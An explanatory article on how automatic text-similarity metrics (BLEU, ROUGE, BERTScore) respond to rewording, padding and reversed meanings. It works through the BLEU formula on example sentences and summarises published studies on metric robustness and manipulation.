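# How rephrasing and padding change BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore scores

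## What it means to score a text against a reference

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore are automatic metrics that measure how similar a machine's text (the candidate) is to a text that a person wrote for the same task (the reference). Researchers use these scores to judge systems for translation, summarisation and other kinds of text generation. For a translation system, the reference is usually a professional's translation of the same sentence. For a summariser, it is a summary that somebody wrote of the same article.

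### Why closeness stands in for quality

The main reason to score text with a program is to save time and money. When Papineni, Roukos and colleagues proposed the first of the three metrics in *BLEU* in 2002, a round of human judging could take weeks or months, and the work could not be reused for the next version of the system. The four IBM researchers wanted a score that developers could compute after each day's changes to separate good ideas from bad. The name stands for "bilingual evaluation understudy", because the program fills in for skilled judges when they are too slow or too expensive.

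Papineni and colleagues based BLEU on the explicit assumption that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human translation. The later metrics rely on the same idea. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a review of the field by Oliva, Correia and colleagues (2025), describes the usual way to check it, which is to see whether the scores rise and fall with people's ratings.

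In the original test, BLEU scores agreed closely with human ratings. Papineni and colleagues took five sets of Chinese-to-English translations, three by commercial systems and two by people. Ten native speakers of English and ten of Chinese rated 50 sentences from each set on a scale from 1 to 5. The correlation between BLEU and the ratings, where 1 means a perfect rising straight line, was 0.99 for the English speakers and 0.96 for the Chinese speakers. Five data points are weak evidence of a correlation, and two of the five came from human translators, who were well ahead of every machine. But BLEU also put the two closest machines in the right order, and it cost almost nothing to run.

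BLEU runs from 0 to 1, but even good translations by a native English speaker scored only 0.26 against two references. The other human translator scored 0.19, and the best machine scored 0.09. Papineni and colleagues expected low scores, since a translation rarely scores 1 unless it is identical to a reference. When they scored the native speaker's translations against four references instead of two, the score rose to 0.35 because the same translations had more wordings to match.

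The same is true of summaries. *References Matter* (2025) used three collections in which several people had summarised each document, and scored every human summary against the others. The average ROUGE-L scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, were 28.5, 27.5 and 24.9, which are low for summaries that are supposedly good enough to serve as references. Although a candidate identical to a good reference is also good, a good candidate can differ greatly from the reference.

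A newer difficulty is that the reference may be worse than the text being scored. In the same study, three master's students in computational linguistics rated summaries without knowing whether a person or a language model had written them, and they typically rated the models' summaries higher. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 averaged 4.75 out of 5 for coherence, against 4.54 for the human summaries. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, concludes that comparing a machine's text with a human's makes no sense if we expect the machine's to be better.

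### How to measure closeness

The simplest way to compare two texts is to count the words and phrases they share. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. *Rain fell heavily* contains three 1-grams, or unigrams, which are its words, and two 2-grams, or bigrams, which are *rain fell* and *fell heavily*.

Suppose the reference is *rain fell all night* and the candidate is *rain fell heavily*. Precision is the share of the candidate that also occurs in the reference, here two words of three, or 2/3. Recall is the share of the reference that also occurs in the candidate, here two words of four, or 1/2. Adding words that don't match lowers precision, and omitting reference words lowers recall. Matching bigrams is stricter because word order counts. Only *rain fell* matches, so precision drops to 1/2 and recall to 1/3.

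F1 combines the two figures into one. It is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which for the single words above comes to 4/7, or about 0.57. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, and that is the point of using it. The one-word candidate *rain* has a perfect precision of 1 and a recall of 1/4. An ordinary average would give it 0.63, more than the fuller candidate gets on either kind of average. Its F1 is 0.4.

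All of this arithmetic treats different words, such as *heavily* and *hard*, as mismatches, however close they are in meaning. Contextual embeddings offer a way around this. A contextual embedding is a list of numbers, typically hundreds, that a language model uses to represent a word in its sentence. The word *bank* gets one list in *she sat on the river bank* and another in *she robbed the bank*. Words with similar uses tend to get similar lists, so the list for *branch* in *he works at the local branch* should be closer to the list for the second *bank* than to the list for the first.

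Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how near two such lists are. To compute it, we multiply the lists entry by entry, add the products, and divide the sum by the product of the lists' lengths. A list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the products for (3, 4) and (4, 3) add up to 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products add up to 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. Similarity ranges from −1 for lists that point in opposite directions to 1 for lists that point in the same direction.

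### Three metrics and who still uses them

BLEU, from 2002, is a precision measure for translation. It counts n-grams that match the reference, usually up to four words long, and lowers the score of candidates that are too short. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) in 2004 for summaries. It emphasizes recall because a summary that leaves out the main points is a bad summary. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced a metric for text generation in general and tested it on the output of 363 translation and image-captioning systems. The metric keeps precision, recall and F1 but replaces exact matches with cosine similarities between contextual embeddings.

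By 2010, as Reiter recalls, reviewers expected BLEU in a translation paper and ROUGE in a summarisation paper, and human evaluation had become unusual at the main conferences. Both metrics are still common. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from four conferences between 2020 and 2025, using language models to read the papers and people to check samples of the results. About 95% of the papers used automatic metrics, and 81.5% of those on translation reported BLEU. *References Matter* found ROUGE in 79% of summarisation papers from 2023 and 2024, and BERTScore in 44%. The metrics are also used outside computer science. *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025), a review of 113 studies, found ROUGE in 74 of them, BLEU in 60 and BERTScore in 20.

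Yang and colleagues found that the share of papers using LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to grade a text, rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025, more than the 43% that used human evaluation. The older metrics mostly remained in use alongside them. Yang and colleagues call this "metric inertia" and partly attribute it to the datasets, which typically supply only one reference per item and so encourage a quick overlap count. Some researchers now report the scores but give them little weight. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), a paper on generating peer reviews and replies to them, includes both BLEU and ROUGE but treats them as secondary diagnostics and relies on other measures to choose between models.

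Researchers often don't state which quality a metric is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues had annotators check 50 papers for such statements. The annotators found one for 12% of the uses of BLEU, 11% of the uses of ROUGE and none of the uses of BERTScore.

### Two different faults

A similarity score can go wrong by penalizing a rewording that keeps the meaning or by rewarding a change that doesn't improve the text. People tend to treat these as one problem, but they harm different people.

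BLEU has penalized rewording since it was introduced. In a footnote, Papineni and colleagues describe a system that writes "East Asian economy" where all the references happen to have "economy of East Asia". The phrase is fluent and correct, but it loses heavily on the longer n-grams. They argued that BLEU needs to be right only on average over a whole test set, and that the effect cancels out because BLEU treats all systems alike and the references come from translators with different styles. This is reasonable if every system departs from the references about equally often, but a system that habitually rephrases will be penalized throughout the test set, and averaging won't remove that penalty. The argument is also weaker when there is only one reference, which is now the usual case.

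A radiologist may write that an X-ray shows a "blunted costophrenic angle", meaning that the sharp corner between the ribs and the diaphragm looks rounded, or "trace pleural effusion", meaning a little fluid around the lung. *Toward Guarantees for Clinical Reasoning in Vision Language Models via Formal Verification* (2026) treats the two phrases as clinically equivalent, though they share no words. Seven models that write such reports all got BLEU scores of about 0.02 or less on full reports. Some of those reports were no doubt wrong, but readers cannot tell from a score of 0.02 whether a report is wrong or is correct but worded differently from the reference.

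Gaming a metric, in the strict sense, means padding a candidate text or polishing its phrasing so that the score rises although the text contains no more of what the task asked for. Losing points for an honest paraphrase is a different problem, since nobody has cheated. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) makes the same distinction, testing for metrics whose scores rise significantly after "meaningless elongation" or after a language model has rephrased the text.

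Both faults arise when a score depends more on a text's wording than on its content. Zhang and colleagues illustrate both with the reference *people like foreign cars*. BLEU scores *people like visiting places abroad* higher than *consumers prefer imported cars*, because the sentence about travel repeats the reference's first two words in order, while the faithful paraphrase repeats only the last. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn had already argued in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (2006) that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Good rewordings lose marks, so a translation can improve without a better score, and a score can rise through matches that have nothing to do with quality.

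Two texts can have similar embeddings and still disagree, because embeddings reflect how words are used, and *accepted* and *rejected* appear in much the same sentences. Oliva and colleagues warn that embedding-based metrics may represent sentences with opposite meanings as similar, for instance when one contains a negation.

If paraphrasing lowers a score, anyone who wants a high score has a reason to guess the reference's phrasing and stick to it, whether or not it is the best wording. Yang and colleagues say the whole field risks optimising for "surface-level reference mimicry".

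### One reference and five candidates

The five candidates below show how these cases differ. Their reference is *the committee rejected the proposal because the costs were too high*, which states a decision and the reason for it.

| | Candidate | Change from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | members turned the plan down since it was too expensive | rewording |
| B | the committee accepted the proposal because the costs were too high | reversal of the decision |
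| C | the committee rejected the proposal | fragment, with no reason |
| D | it is important to note that the committee rejected the proposal | the same fragment with padding in front |
| E | the committee rejected the proposal and the reasons given were many | the same fragment with a nearly empty ending |

A ranks first on content because it has both the decision and the reason, although it shares hardly any words with the reference. *Members* is arguably vaguer than *the committee*, but anyone who knows which meeting is being discussed loses no information.

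C and D tie for second place because both state the decision but not the reason, and D's six extra words add no information about the committee. E ranks with them or slightly below. It ends by claiming there were many reasons but names none, and the reference gives only one.

B comes last, even though it differs from the reference by one word and mentions the costs, which C never does. In B, the committee accepts a proposal for being too expensive, so a reader who relied on it would be wrong about the decision, which C, D and E all get right.

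## Which changes to a text should change its score

The five committee sentences were ranked by what each one tells a reader. We can test a metric against the same standard by editing a text and checking how its score changes. A score for content should stay about the same when a rewrite keeps the meaning, should not rise when padding is added, and should fall when information is lost, corrupted or reversed.

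Kané, Kocyigit and colleagues (2019) proposed an early version of this standard in *Towards Neural Similarity Evaluators*. They wanted a metric to separate sentences that agree from sentences that contradict each other or are unrelated, and to keep lowering the score as errors accumulate. *SAGE* (2025), a benchmark for similarity measures, sets an order for long documents such as laws and news articles. A copy with typos or swapped synonyms should score closest to the original, followed by a summary, then a copy with negated or altered facts. This order treats changing the facts as worse than omitting most of the document, even though the altered copy keeps nearly all of the original's words. The committee sentences follow the same order, with the fragment (C) above the reversal (B).

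### The required directions

The table below applies the standard to nine changes. The last seven come from *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The paper sorts such changes into degradations, which remove or corrupt information, and manipulations, which are meant to raise the score without adding information.

| Change | Example or method | A content score should |
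|---|---|---|
| Synonym swap | *rejected the proposal* becomes *turned down the proposal* | stay about the same |
| Reordering | *because the costs were too high* moves to the front of the sentence | stay about the same |
| Restyling by a language model | a model rewrites the whole text in another style but keeps every claim | stay about the same |
| Fixed filler sentences | the same empty sentences go into every text | not rise |
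| Deletion of every other sentence | half the sentences disappear, while headings and order stay | fall |
| Deletion and refilling | a language model fills the gaps, using only the sentences that remain | fall |
| Reversed verdict | *accept* becomes *reject*, on the same topic and in the same structure | fall |
| Hedging | *the method is effective* becomes *the method may have some merit* | not rise |
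| Exaggeration | *a reasonable approach* becomes *a groundbreaking contribution* | not rise |

In *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, Xu and colleagues had a language model replace deleted sentences in a review with plausible ones in the same style. They did this because deletion alone is an easy test. It also shortens the text, so a metric that simply rewards length would pass. The replacements restored the text's length and smoothness but not what the reviewer had said. Xu and colleagues also had a model write a whole review from only the abstract of the paper under review. The result was fluent and on topic, but the model had no access to the experiments it was judging.

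These directions hold on average but can fail for a single text. Deleting a sentence improves a text if the sentence was wrong. Honest reviewers may also disagree about a paper, and if the candidate review's verdict is the opposite of the reference's, reversing it brings the two reviews closer together. Xu and colleagues test the average change over a dataset, which allows for such cases as long as honest reviewers agree more often than not.

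Knowing which way a score should move also doesn't settle how far it should move. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) had 15 computer science graduates rate, from 0 to 10, how much each type of change alters a sentence. This let them compare the drop in a metric's score with the drop a person would give. A metric that lowers its score a little for a reversed meaning and a lot for a misspelling moves in the right direction both times but is still a poor measure of content.

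### When a rewrite stops preserving meaning

Small edits can change a text's meaning more than large ones. *perturber* (2026) describes a tool that rewords texts automatically. A judge compared the altered texts with the originals and found the same meaning in every case where the tool had changed the formatting or added padding, but in only 74% of the cases where it had made word-level changes. Rewrites by a language model moved much further from the original wording, but the judge still read them as the same question. Their median edit distance, a measure of how much of the text differs, went up to 0.52, against 0.13 for changes to single characters.

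Few words have exact synonyms. *The committee shelved the proposal* means nearly the same as *the committee rejected the proposal*, but a shelved proposal may come back. That difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether work starts this year, but it does matter to the person who wrote the proposal and has to decide whether to wait. Whether the swap preserves the meaning therefore depends on what readers need from the text, so a metric's designers have to decide which readers they have in mind.

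Rephrasing can also change a text's meaning partially. *Beyond BLEU* (2026), a paper on evaluating sign language translation, uses separate tests for full paraphrases, for partial paraphrases that people have graded by closeness, and for pairs of sentences that share most of their words but may differ in meaning. On the partial paraphrases, a good score should decline roughly as the human grades do.

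Hedging and exaggeration fall in this grey area. Xu and colleagues treat both as manipulations, so they require only that the score not rise. There is a good case for requiring it to fall, because an editor learns less from *may have some merit* than from *is effective*, and a reviewer who calls a merely reasonable approach groundbreaking misleads the editor. Manipulations and degradations also overlap, since Xu and colleagues count a shift towards praise or criticism as a manipulation and a reversed verdict as a degradation, and a strong enough shift is a reversal. Requiring only that the score not rise is weaker but safer to test, since hardly anyone would argue that a review deserves more credit for becoming vaguer.

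### Whether fluency is part of quality

Kané and colleagues count grammatical mistakes as corruption, which should lower a score. Sai and colleagues do the same with jumbled sentences such as "We badminton every evening play." Xu and colleagues treat rephrasing by a language model as a manipulation, which should not raise a score. These requirements can conflict, because a language model also corrects mistakes when it rephrases a text, and if adding mistakes should lower the score, correcting them should raise it.

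Most of the conflict disappears once we say what the score is meant to measure. Correcting mistakes that make a sentence hard to understand restores information, so it should raise even a score that measures only content. Further polish makes the text more pleasant to read but adds no information, so it should raise only a score for overall quality.

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* justifies leaving style out of the score on the practical grounds that language models already write well. If every system is fluent, fluency does little to separate them. This is reasonable for peer reviews, where the editor mainly wants to know what is wrong with the paper. It is less convincing for translation, since readers of a translated novel also care about the quality of the prose.

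Translation researchers disagree about whether to rate accuracy and fluency separately. The early rounds of WMT, an annual translation competition, had people rate adequacy (whether the translation carries over what the original says) separately from fluency. The organisers later moved to rankings and then to a single score. Sai and colleagues thought the single score was justified because an earlier study had found a correlation of 0.69 between the two ratings. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (2025) argues that the ratings should be separate again because accuracy and naturalness trade off against each other, whichever measure of accuracy is used. Both findings can be true. Weak systems tend to be bad at both, which produces a correlation across systems, while a strong system often has to choose between staying close to the original and sounding natural.

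*Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that most popular translation metrics track adequacy (whether a translation preserves the source's meaning) more closely than fluency (whether it reads naturally). The tests used to judge those metrics also favor adequacy, partly because of the mix of translations in the test sets. A metric can therefore do well in these tests partly because it shares their bias.

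Changes to organisation are harder to classify than changes to grammar. When Xu and colleagues had a language model reorganise peer reviews as well as reword them, scores rose slightly under a metric that an earlier study had found robust to rewording alone. They suspect that the new arrangement made the reviews easier to match with the references. It may also have made them easier for an editor to follow, in which case some people would say the reviews deserved the higher scores.

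A single score cannot capture all of these differences. Sai and colleagues collected human ratings for six kinds of text generation and found that the ratings for most pairs of criteria had a correlation of 0.5 or less. A developer cannot tell from one low score whether a text is fluent but leaves out half the data, or covers all the data in clumsy prose.

### Whether padding should cost anything

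Everyone can agree that padding should not raise a score. Whether it should lower the score depends on the task.

People read summaries to save time, and filler wastes it. If the summary has a length limit, filler also takes the place of useful content. Sai and colleagues list "non-redundancy" as a criterion for summaries, which means repeating nothing and covering as much as possible in the space available. By this criterion, the padded committee sentence (D) should rank below the plain fragment (C), although the two tie on content. Additions are even less acceptable in a translation, because they aren't in the original. When Sai and colleagues add extra words to a translation, they expect its adequacy score to fall.

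Reviews of scientific papers are different, because a review may be longer when the referee has found more problems. Maddi and Miotti (2023), in *On the peer review reports*, used 85,093 records from Publons, a peer-review tracking website, and found that papers with longer referee reports tended to collect more citations later. They think this is because referees who write longer reports ask for more improvements. The data are also consistent with other explanations, such as promising papers attracting more careful referees. But a metric that deducted points for every extra word would penalize careful referees as well as wordy ones.

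A score should penalize filler, where the task calls for it, rather than length. Cuts should likewise be judged by what they remove. Xu and colleagues include a degradation that shortens a text to about a tenth of its length, which removes evidence and caveats, so the score should fall. Removing only filler should leave a content score unchanged and raise a score that also rewards concision.

### How people rated padded reviews

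We can't leave all of these decisions to human raters and choose whichever metric agrees with them best, because people don't reliably ignore or dislike padding. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a randomised experiment.

They chose ten papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, and picked one review of each at random. They then wrote a longer version of each review by hand, taking care not to make it better. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, wrote out the answers to the form's multiple-choice questions and announced what was coming next. In one review, "Training efficiency" became "The second con in my opinion is regarding the training efficiency." The average length rose from 268 words to 755.

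The 458 raters had reviewed other papers for the conference or supervised their reviewing. Each rated one review, with access to the paper, and was randomly assigned either the original or the padded version. They were not told that the experiment was about length. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "good", the original reviews averaged 3.73 and the padded ones 4.29. For a random pair of ratings, one of each version of the same review, the padded version scored higher 64% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with the 50% expected if length had no effect.

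The raters also scored four separate criteria on five-point scales. None of the four concerned concision, so the raters had no reason to mark the padded reviews down or up for their length. The padded reviews scored higher on all four. The largest gain, 0.83 points, was for whether the review covered everything it should. A review with the abstract pasted in arguably does cover more, and it would inform somebody without the paper, but the raters had the paper. The padded reviews also gained 0.31 points for how well they supported their judgments, although Goldberg and colleagues had added no new arguments.

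The experiment used only ten reviews, and its raters were volunteers whose ratings had no consequences. They hadn't reviewed the papers, and people who know a paper well may be harder to impress. But raters got one version or the other at random, so we can attribute the difference to the padding. An earlier survey had found that authors rated longer reviews as slightly more helpful, but those reviews may really have been better.

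A review's recommendation swayed people, as did its length. In a separate part of the study, authors rated reviews that recommended accepting their paper 1.4 points higher than comparable reviews that recommended rejecting it. When two people compared the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time.

If a metric perfectly reproduced the ratings in the length experiment, a reviewer could gain half a point by nearly tripling a review's length with filler. Yet that metric would get the best possible result on the usual test, which is agreement with people.

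### Statistical and strategic alignment

Xu and colleagues name two properties a metric needs, statistical alignment and strategic alignment. A metric is statistically aligned if its scores agree with human ratings. It is strategically aligned if it lowers a text's score when the text loses information and doesn't raise the score for changes that add no relevant information.

The word "strategic" reflects the idea's origin in research on how to pay people for honest reports when nobody can check the answers. Someone paid for a report can cheat by doing less work, which the degradations imitate, or by writing whatever the payment formula rewards, which the manipulations imitate.

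A metric can agree with human ratings without resisting manipulation, or resist manipulation without agreeing with human ratings. For example, the word count of honest reviews may agree fairly well with human ratings, because thorough reviewers tend to write more. Once reviewers know they are scored by word count, they can pad their reviews, and the agreement disappears. A metric that gives every text the same score can't be manipulated, but it is useless, which is why the standard requires scores to fall when a text is degraded. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, LLM judges agreed best with human ratings, but most of the manipulations raised the scores they gave.

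A metric can pass these tests and still be unsafe to optimise, because the list of manipulations is fixed and a system trained to raise the score may find one that isn't on it. Xu and colleagues suggest adding an adversary that searches for new manipulations.

The manipulation test is also one-sided. A metric passes if rephrasing doesn't raise the average score, so it can pass even if it lowers the score of every honest paraphrase. That is reasonable if the only concern is cheating, but it doesn't protect honest writers. The table therefore requires the score to stay about the same after a rewrite, and a full set of tests needs edits like those of Sai and colleagues, who swap in synonyms or change *we are* to *we're* and count any drop in the score as an error.

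## How BLEU counts matching word sequences

Ranking the committee sentences by BLEU gives the opposite order to ranking them by content. The reversed decision (B) scores 0.742, the padded fragment (D) 0.351, the plain fragment (C) 0.301 and the faithful rewording (A) 0. We can do the calculation by hand and trace each score to the step that causes it.

### The formula

BLEU starts from four n-gram precisions, p1 to p4, for sequences of one to four words. Papineni and colleagues reasoned that single-word matches show whether a translation has the right content, while longer matches show whether it reads well.

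Repetition can inflate plain precision. Papineni and colleagues give the example of a candidate that repeats the word *the* seven times, scored against the reference *the cat is on the mat*. All seven words occur in the reference, so plain precision is 7/7. BLEU prevents this by clipping each n-gram's match count to the number of times the n-gram appears in the reference. The reference contains *the* twice, so p1 drops to 2/7.

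Precision falls steeply as n-grams get longer, so an ordinary average would mostly reflect single-word matches. BLEU instead uses the geometric mean, multiplying the four precisions and taking the fourth root. But if any one precision is zero, the product is zero too.

Precision also favors short candidates. Every n-gram in C matches, so all four of its precisions are 1, although C leaves out the reason for the decision. Recall would catch the omission, but as Callison-Burch and colleagues explain, recall is hard to define when there are several references. BLEU has a brevity penalty in its place. If c is the length of the candidate and r the length of the reference,

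brevity penalty = 1 if c > r, and exp(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r,

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A candidate half as long as its reference gets exp(−1), or about 0.37. The full score is

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4).

Many papers multiply the result by 100, so 0.306 and 30.6 are the same score.

| Candidate | Words | p1 | p2 | p3 | p4 | Brevity penalty | BLEU |
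|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, rewording | 10 | 2/10 | 0/9 | 0/8 | 0/7 | 0.905 | 0 |
| B, reversed decision | 11 | 10/11 | 8/10 | 6/9 | 5/8 | 1 | 0.742 |
| C, fragment | 5 | 5/5 | 4/4 | 3/3 | 2/2 | 0.301 | 0.301 |
| D, padded fragment | 11 | 5/11 | 4/10 | 3/9 | 2/8 | 1 | 0.351 |

Candidate A shares only *the* and *too* with the reference and has no matching bigram, so its score is 0 regardless of its meaning. Candidate B has *accepted* where the reference has *rejected*, so it loses one unigram match, two bigram matches, three trigram matches and three 4-gram matches. A harmless misspelling of *rejected* would remove the same matches, because BLEU only checks whether each sequence matches exactly.

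### Why an empty opening raises the score

C loses points only for its length. It has 5 words and the reference has 11, so its brevity penalty, and therefore its score, is exp(1 − 11/5) = exp(−1.2) = 0.301.

D adds six words at the start, *it is important to note that*, none of which occur in the reference. The number of matches stays the same while the number of n-grams grows, so the precisions fall to 5/11, 4/10, 3/9 and 2/8. Their product is 1/66, and its fourth root is 0.351. But D is now as long as the reference, so the length penalty no longer applies. The filler lowers the precision part of the score from 1 to 0.351 and raises the penalty factor from 0.301 to 1, for a net gain of 17%.

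The flaw is in the brevity penalty, which BLEU uses in place of recall but which depends only on the number of words. A recall score would have increased only if the six extra words covered more of the reference.

Four filler words would have scored higher than six, at 0.357. A seventh makes the candidate longer than the reference, so there is no brevity penalty left to remove. The extra word only lowers precision, and the score drops to 0.317. With eight filler words the score is 0.289, lower than the fragment's score with no padding.

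The gain can be larger in long texts, where there are almost as many 4-grams as words. Padding such a text from length c to the reference length r multiplies its precision by about c/r and removes a penalty of exp(1 − r/c), so the score changes by a factor of about (c/r) × exp(r/c − 1). The gain is about 36% for a text half as long as its reference and 0.6% for one nine-tenths as long, however good the rest of the text is. Padding is therefore a serious weakness of BLEU for systems that leave a lot out, but hardly matters for systems whose output is already about the right length.

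### Whole test sets and single sentences

Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score a whole test set at once. It adds up the matches from every sentence and divides by the total number of n-grams, instead of averaging sentence scores. It also adds up the sentence lengths and applies a single brevity penalty.

With pooled counts, a sentence with no matching bigrams no longer reduces the score to zero. For a test set of A and B, each with the committee reference, the pooled precisions are 12/21, 8/19, 6/17 and 5/15, and the score is 0.391. A still lowers the score because it adds nine bigrams to the denominator and no matches to the numerator.

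Pooling also changes how padding affects the score. A test set of B and C scores 0.554, and replacing C with its padded version, D, lowers the score to 0.547. B and C together have 16 words against 22 in the references, so their brevity penalty is smaller than C's alone, and removing it doesn't make up for the loss of precision. Padding raises the score if the output as a whole is short enough, and the filler can go in any sentence, so extra words in one translation can cancel the penalty for a fragment elsewhere.

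Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that BLEU was meant for large documents with several references, but researchers very often use it on single sentences with one reference. Zeros are common there because many acceptable translations share no run of four words with the reference. The usual fix is smoothing, which replaces zero matches with a small positive number. SacreBLEU, a widely used program for computing BLEU, by default counts the first zero as half a match, the next as a quarter and the next as an eighth. With this setting A scores 0.045 instead of 0, still far below the other three. Smoothing avoids the zero score, but BLEU still doesn't count *turned the plan down* as a match for *rejected the proposal*.

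### Thousands of word orders with one score

BLEU counts matching n-grams but ignores where in the sentence they occur. In 2006, Callison-Burch and colleagues calculated how many ways a translation can be reordered without lowering its score.

A candidate of k words has k − 1 pairs of neighbouring words. If b of these pairs match a reference, the other k − 1 − b don't, and cutting the sentence at each of those mismatches leaves k − b pieces. Every longer match lies inside one piece, because all the pairs within it match too. We can therefore shuffle the pieces without losing a single match or changing the length. The number of possible orders is

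(k − b)! = (k − b) × (k − b − 1) × … × 1.

Their example comes from a 2005 translation evaluation. The output describes a prisoner who "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane" and ends in broken English. It has 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and 10 matching bigrams. Keeping those bigrams intact leaves 8 pieces, which can be arranged in 8! = 40,320 orders. One order begins "which will he was, when taken". None scores lower than the original, and some could score higher if the shuffling creates a new match. Some translations in the same evaluation had more than 10^73 possible orders.

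The padded committee sentence has 11 words and 4 matching bigrams, so its words can be arranged in 7! = 5,040 orders that keep those bigrams intact and score at least 0.351. One of them is *That note is to important it the committee rejected the proposal*. The six filler words don't have to be English, as long as they don't match the reference. Callison-Burch and colleagues make the same point about *when* and *taken*, which match nothing in the references and could be replaced with *black* and *helicopters* without changing the score.

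They acknowledge that this is a theoretical argument about artificial sentences. Translation systems don't usually shuffle their output, and the number of word orders that get the same score shrinks as a translation gets closer to a reference. But the argument does show that two translations of very different quality can have the same score, so they also looked for cases among real systems.

In the Arabic-to-English part of the 2005 evaluation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth under BLEU. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. One of its sentences had "will not attend" where a reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" instead of "meddling". Judges gave that sentence 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy. A competing translation garbled the point about the boycott and got 3 and 2, though it had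 slightly more matching words and bigrams.

BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation in adequacy ratings across all seven entries, but 87% when the human-assisted entry was excluded. The other six were similar statistical systems, most tuned to raise their BLEU scores. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of the same kind, but not for comparing systems that work in very different ways. Seven entries is a small sample, but the conclusion fits the earlier point that penalties for rewording cancel out only among systems that reword about equally often.

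### The same caption for every video

In *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics*, Caglayan, Madhyastha and Specia (2020) tested how high a score a useless system could get. They searched the training data of several datasets for the one sentence that would get the highest BLEU score if given as the answer to every test item.

For MSVD, a collection of short videos with captions, the sentence was "A man is playing", which doesn't say what the man is playing. Used as the caption for all 670 test videos, it scored 30.6, while the strongest captioning model in the comparison scored 47.9.

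Much of this score comes from the references. MSVD has up to 41 captions per video, and an n-gram counts as a match if it occurs in any of them. *A man is* is a common way to begin a caption, and among 41 captions one is likely to be about four words long, which removes most or all of the brevity penalty. The trick worked less well on datasets with fewer captions. For COCO, a set of photographs with five captions each, the best single sentence was about a pizza on a table and scored 9.1, against 34.4 for a real model. With Japanese captions for the same photographs, a sentence about a person skiing scored 16.3, more than the 12.7 of a system that wrote English captions and translated them.

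Caglayan and colleagues used the test references to choose the sentence, which gave the useless system an advantage. A developer without those references would probably choose a slightly worse sentence. But the attack only requires knowing how captions usually begin, not anything about the individual videos.

The same study measured how much different words contribute to the score. Caglayan and colleagues scored one set of human COCO captions against the other four, then replaced selected words with a meaningless symbol. The original captions scored 19.95. Replacing every *a*, which made up 16.7% of the words, lowered the score to 9.20. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen content words lowered it only to 13.63, although those captions lost far more information. Changing every *woman* to *man* lowered the score by about a third of a point.

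Human captions for COCO also scored lower on BLEU than a captioning model's, averaging 19.5 against 30.3 with four references each. People describe a picture in more varied ways, so their captions match the references less often than those of a model that uses the most common phrasing.

### Adding references

BLEU originally used several references to avoid penalizing rewording that preserves meaning. Clipping then limits each n-gram's matches to the highest number of times it appears in any single reference, and r is the length of the reference closest in length to the candidate.

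Adding a reference can help BLEU credit valid rewordings, but it can also create accidental matches. Suppose we add a second reference to the committee example, *the members turned down the plan because it was too expensive*. The rewording (A) now has 9 matching words, 5 bigrams, 2 trigrams and a 4-gram, and its score rises from 0 to 0.331. The reversal (B) stays at 0.742. The padded fragment (D) also rises, from 0.351 to 0.367, because the *it* in its empty opening matches the *it* in the new reference. A therefore still scores lower than D, even though the new reference uses nearly the same words as A.

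On average, extra references can still help. In *A Study in Improving Bleu Reference Coverage* (2020), Bawden, Zhang and colleagues used a language model to paraphrase references for translations into English. The additional references generally brought BLEU closer to human judgments, and where they did, more varied paraphrases helped more. *BLEUBERI* (2025) found that, for answers to general instructions, BLEU agreed better with human preferences as the number of model-written references grew, especially when stronger models had written them.

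High-quality translations turned out to be harder to rank with BLEU. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) studied the 22 English-to-German systems entered in the 2019 WMT competition. They paid professional linguists for a second translation of the test set and for paraphrases of both translations. They measured how well BLEU's ranking of the systems matched the human ranking using Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that the two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

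With the official reference alone, tau was 0.72. The second translation alone gave 0.76. Combining the two gave 0.75, as did using all four texts. The paraphrase of the official reference, used alone, gave a higher tau than any of these, at 0.79.

### Why paraphrased references worked better

Translators tend to follow the original phrase by phrase, so their translations keep traces of its word order and vocabulary. Linguists call this style translationese. A second translator is likely to do the same, so a second reference translation mostly adds more translationese. Systems that translate literally therefore match both references more closely than systems that write more natural German.

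In a trial with 100 sentences, the linguists changed too little to make a difference. Freitag and colleagues then told them to paraphrase as much as possible. The linguists had to read each sentence several times, note the key ideas, write their own version without looking at the sentence, and then change any phrases that were still too similar. For example, the official translation of the headline "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle" keeps the English order. One paraphrase starts instead with the problems of Harlem's churches, which cause the bells to fall silent.

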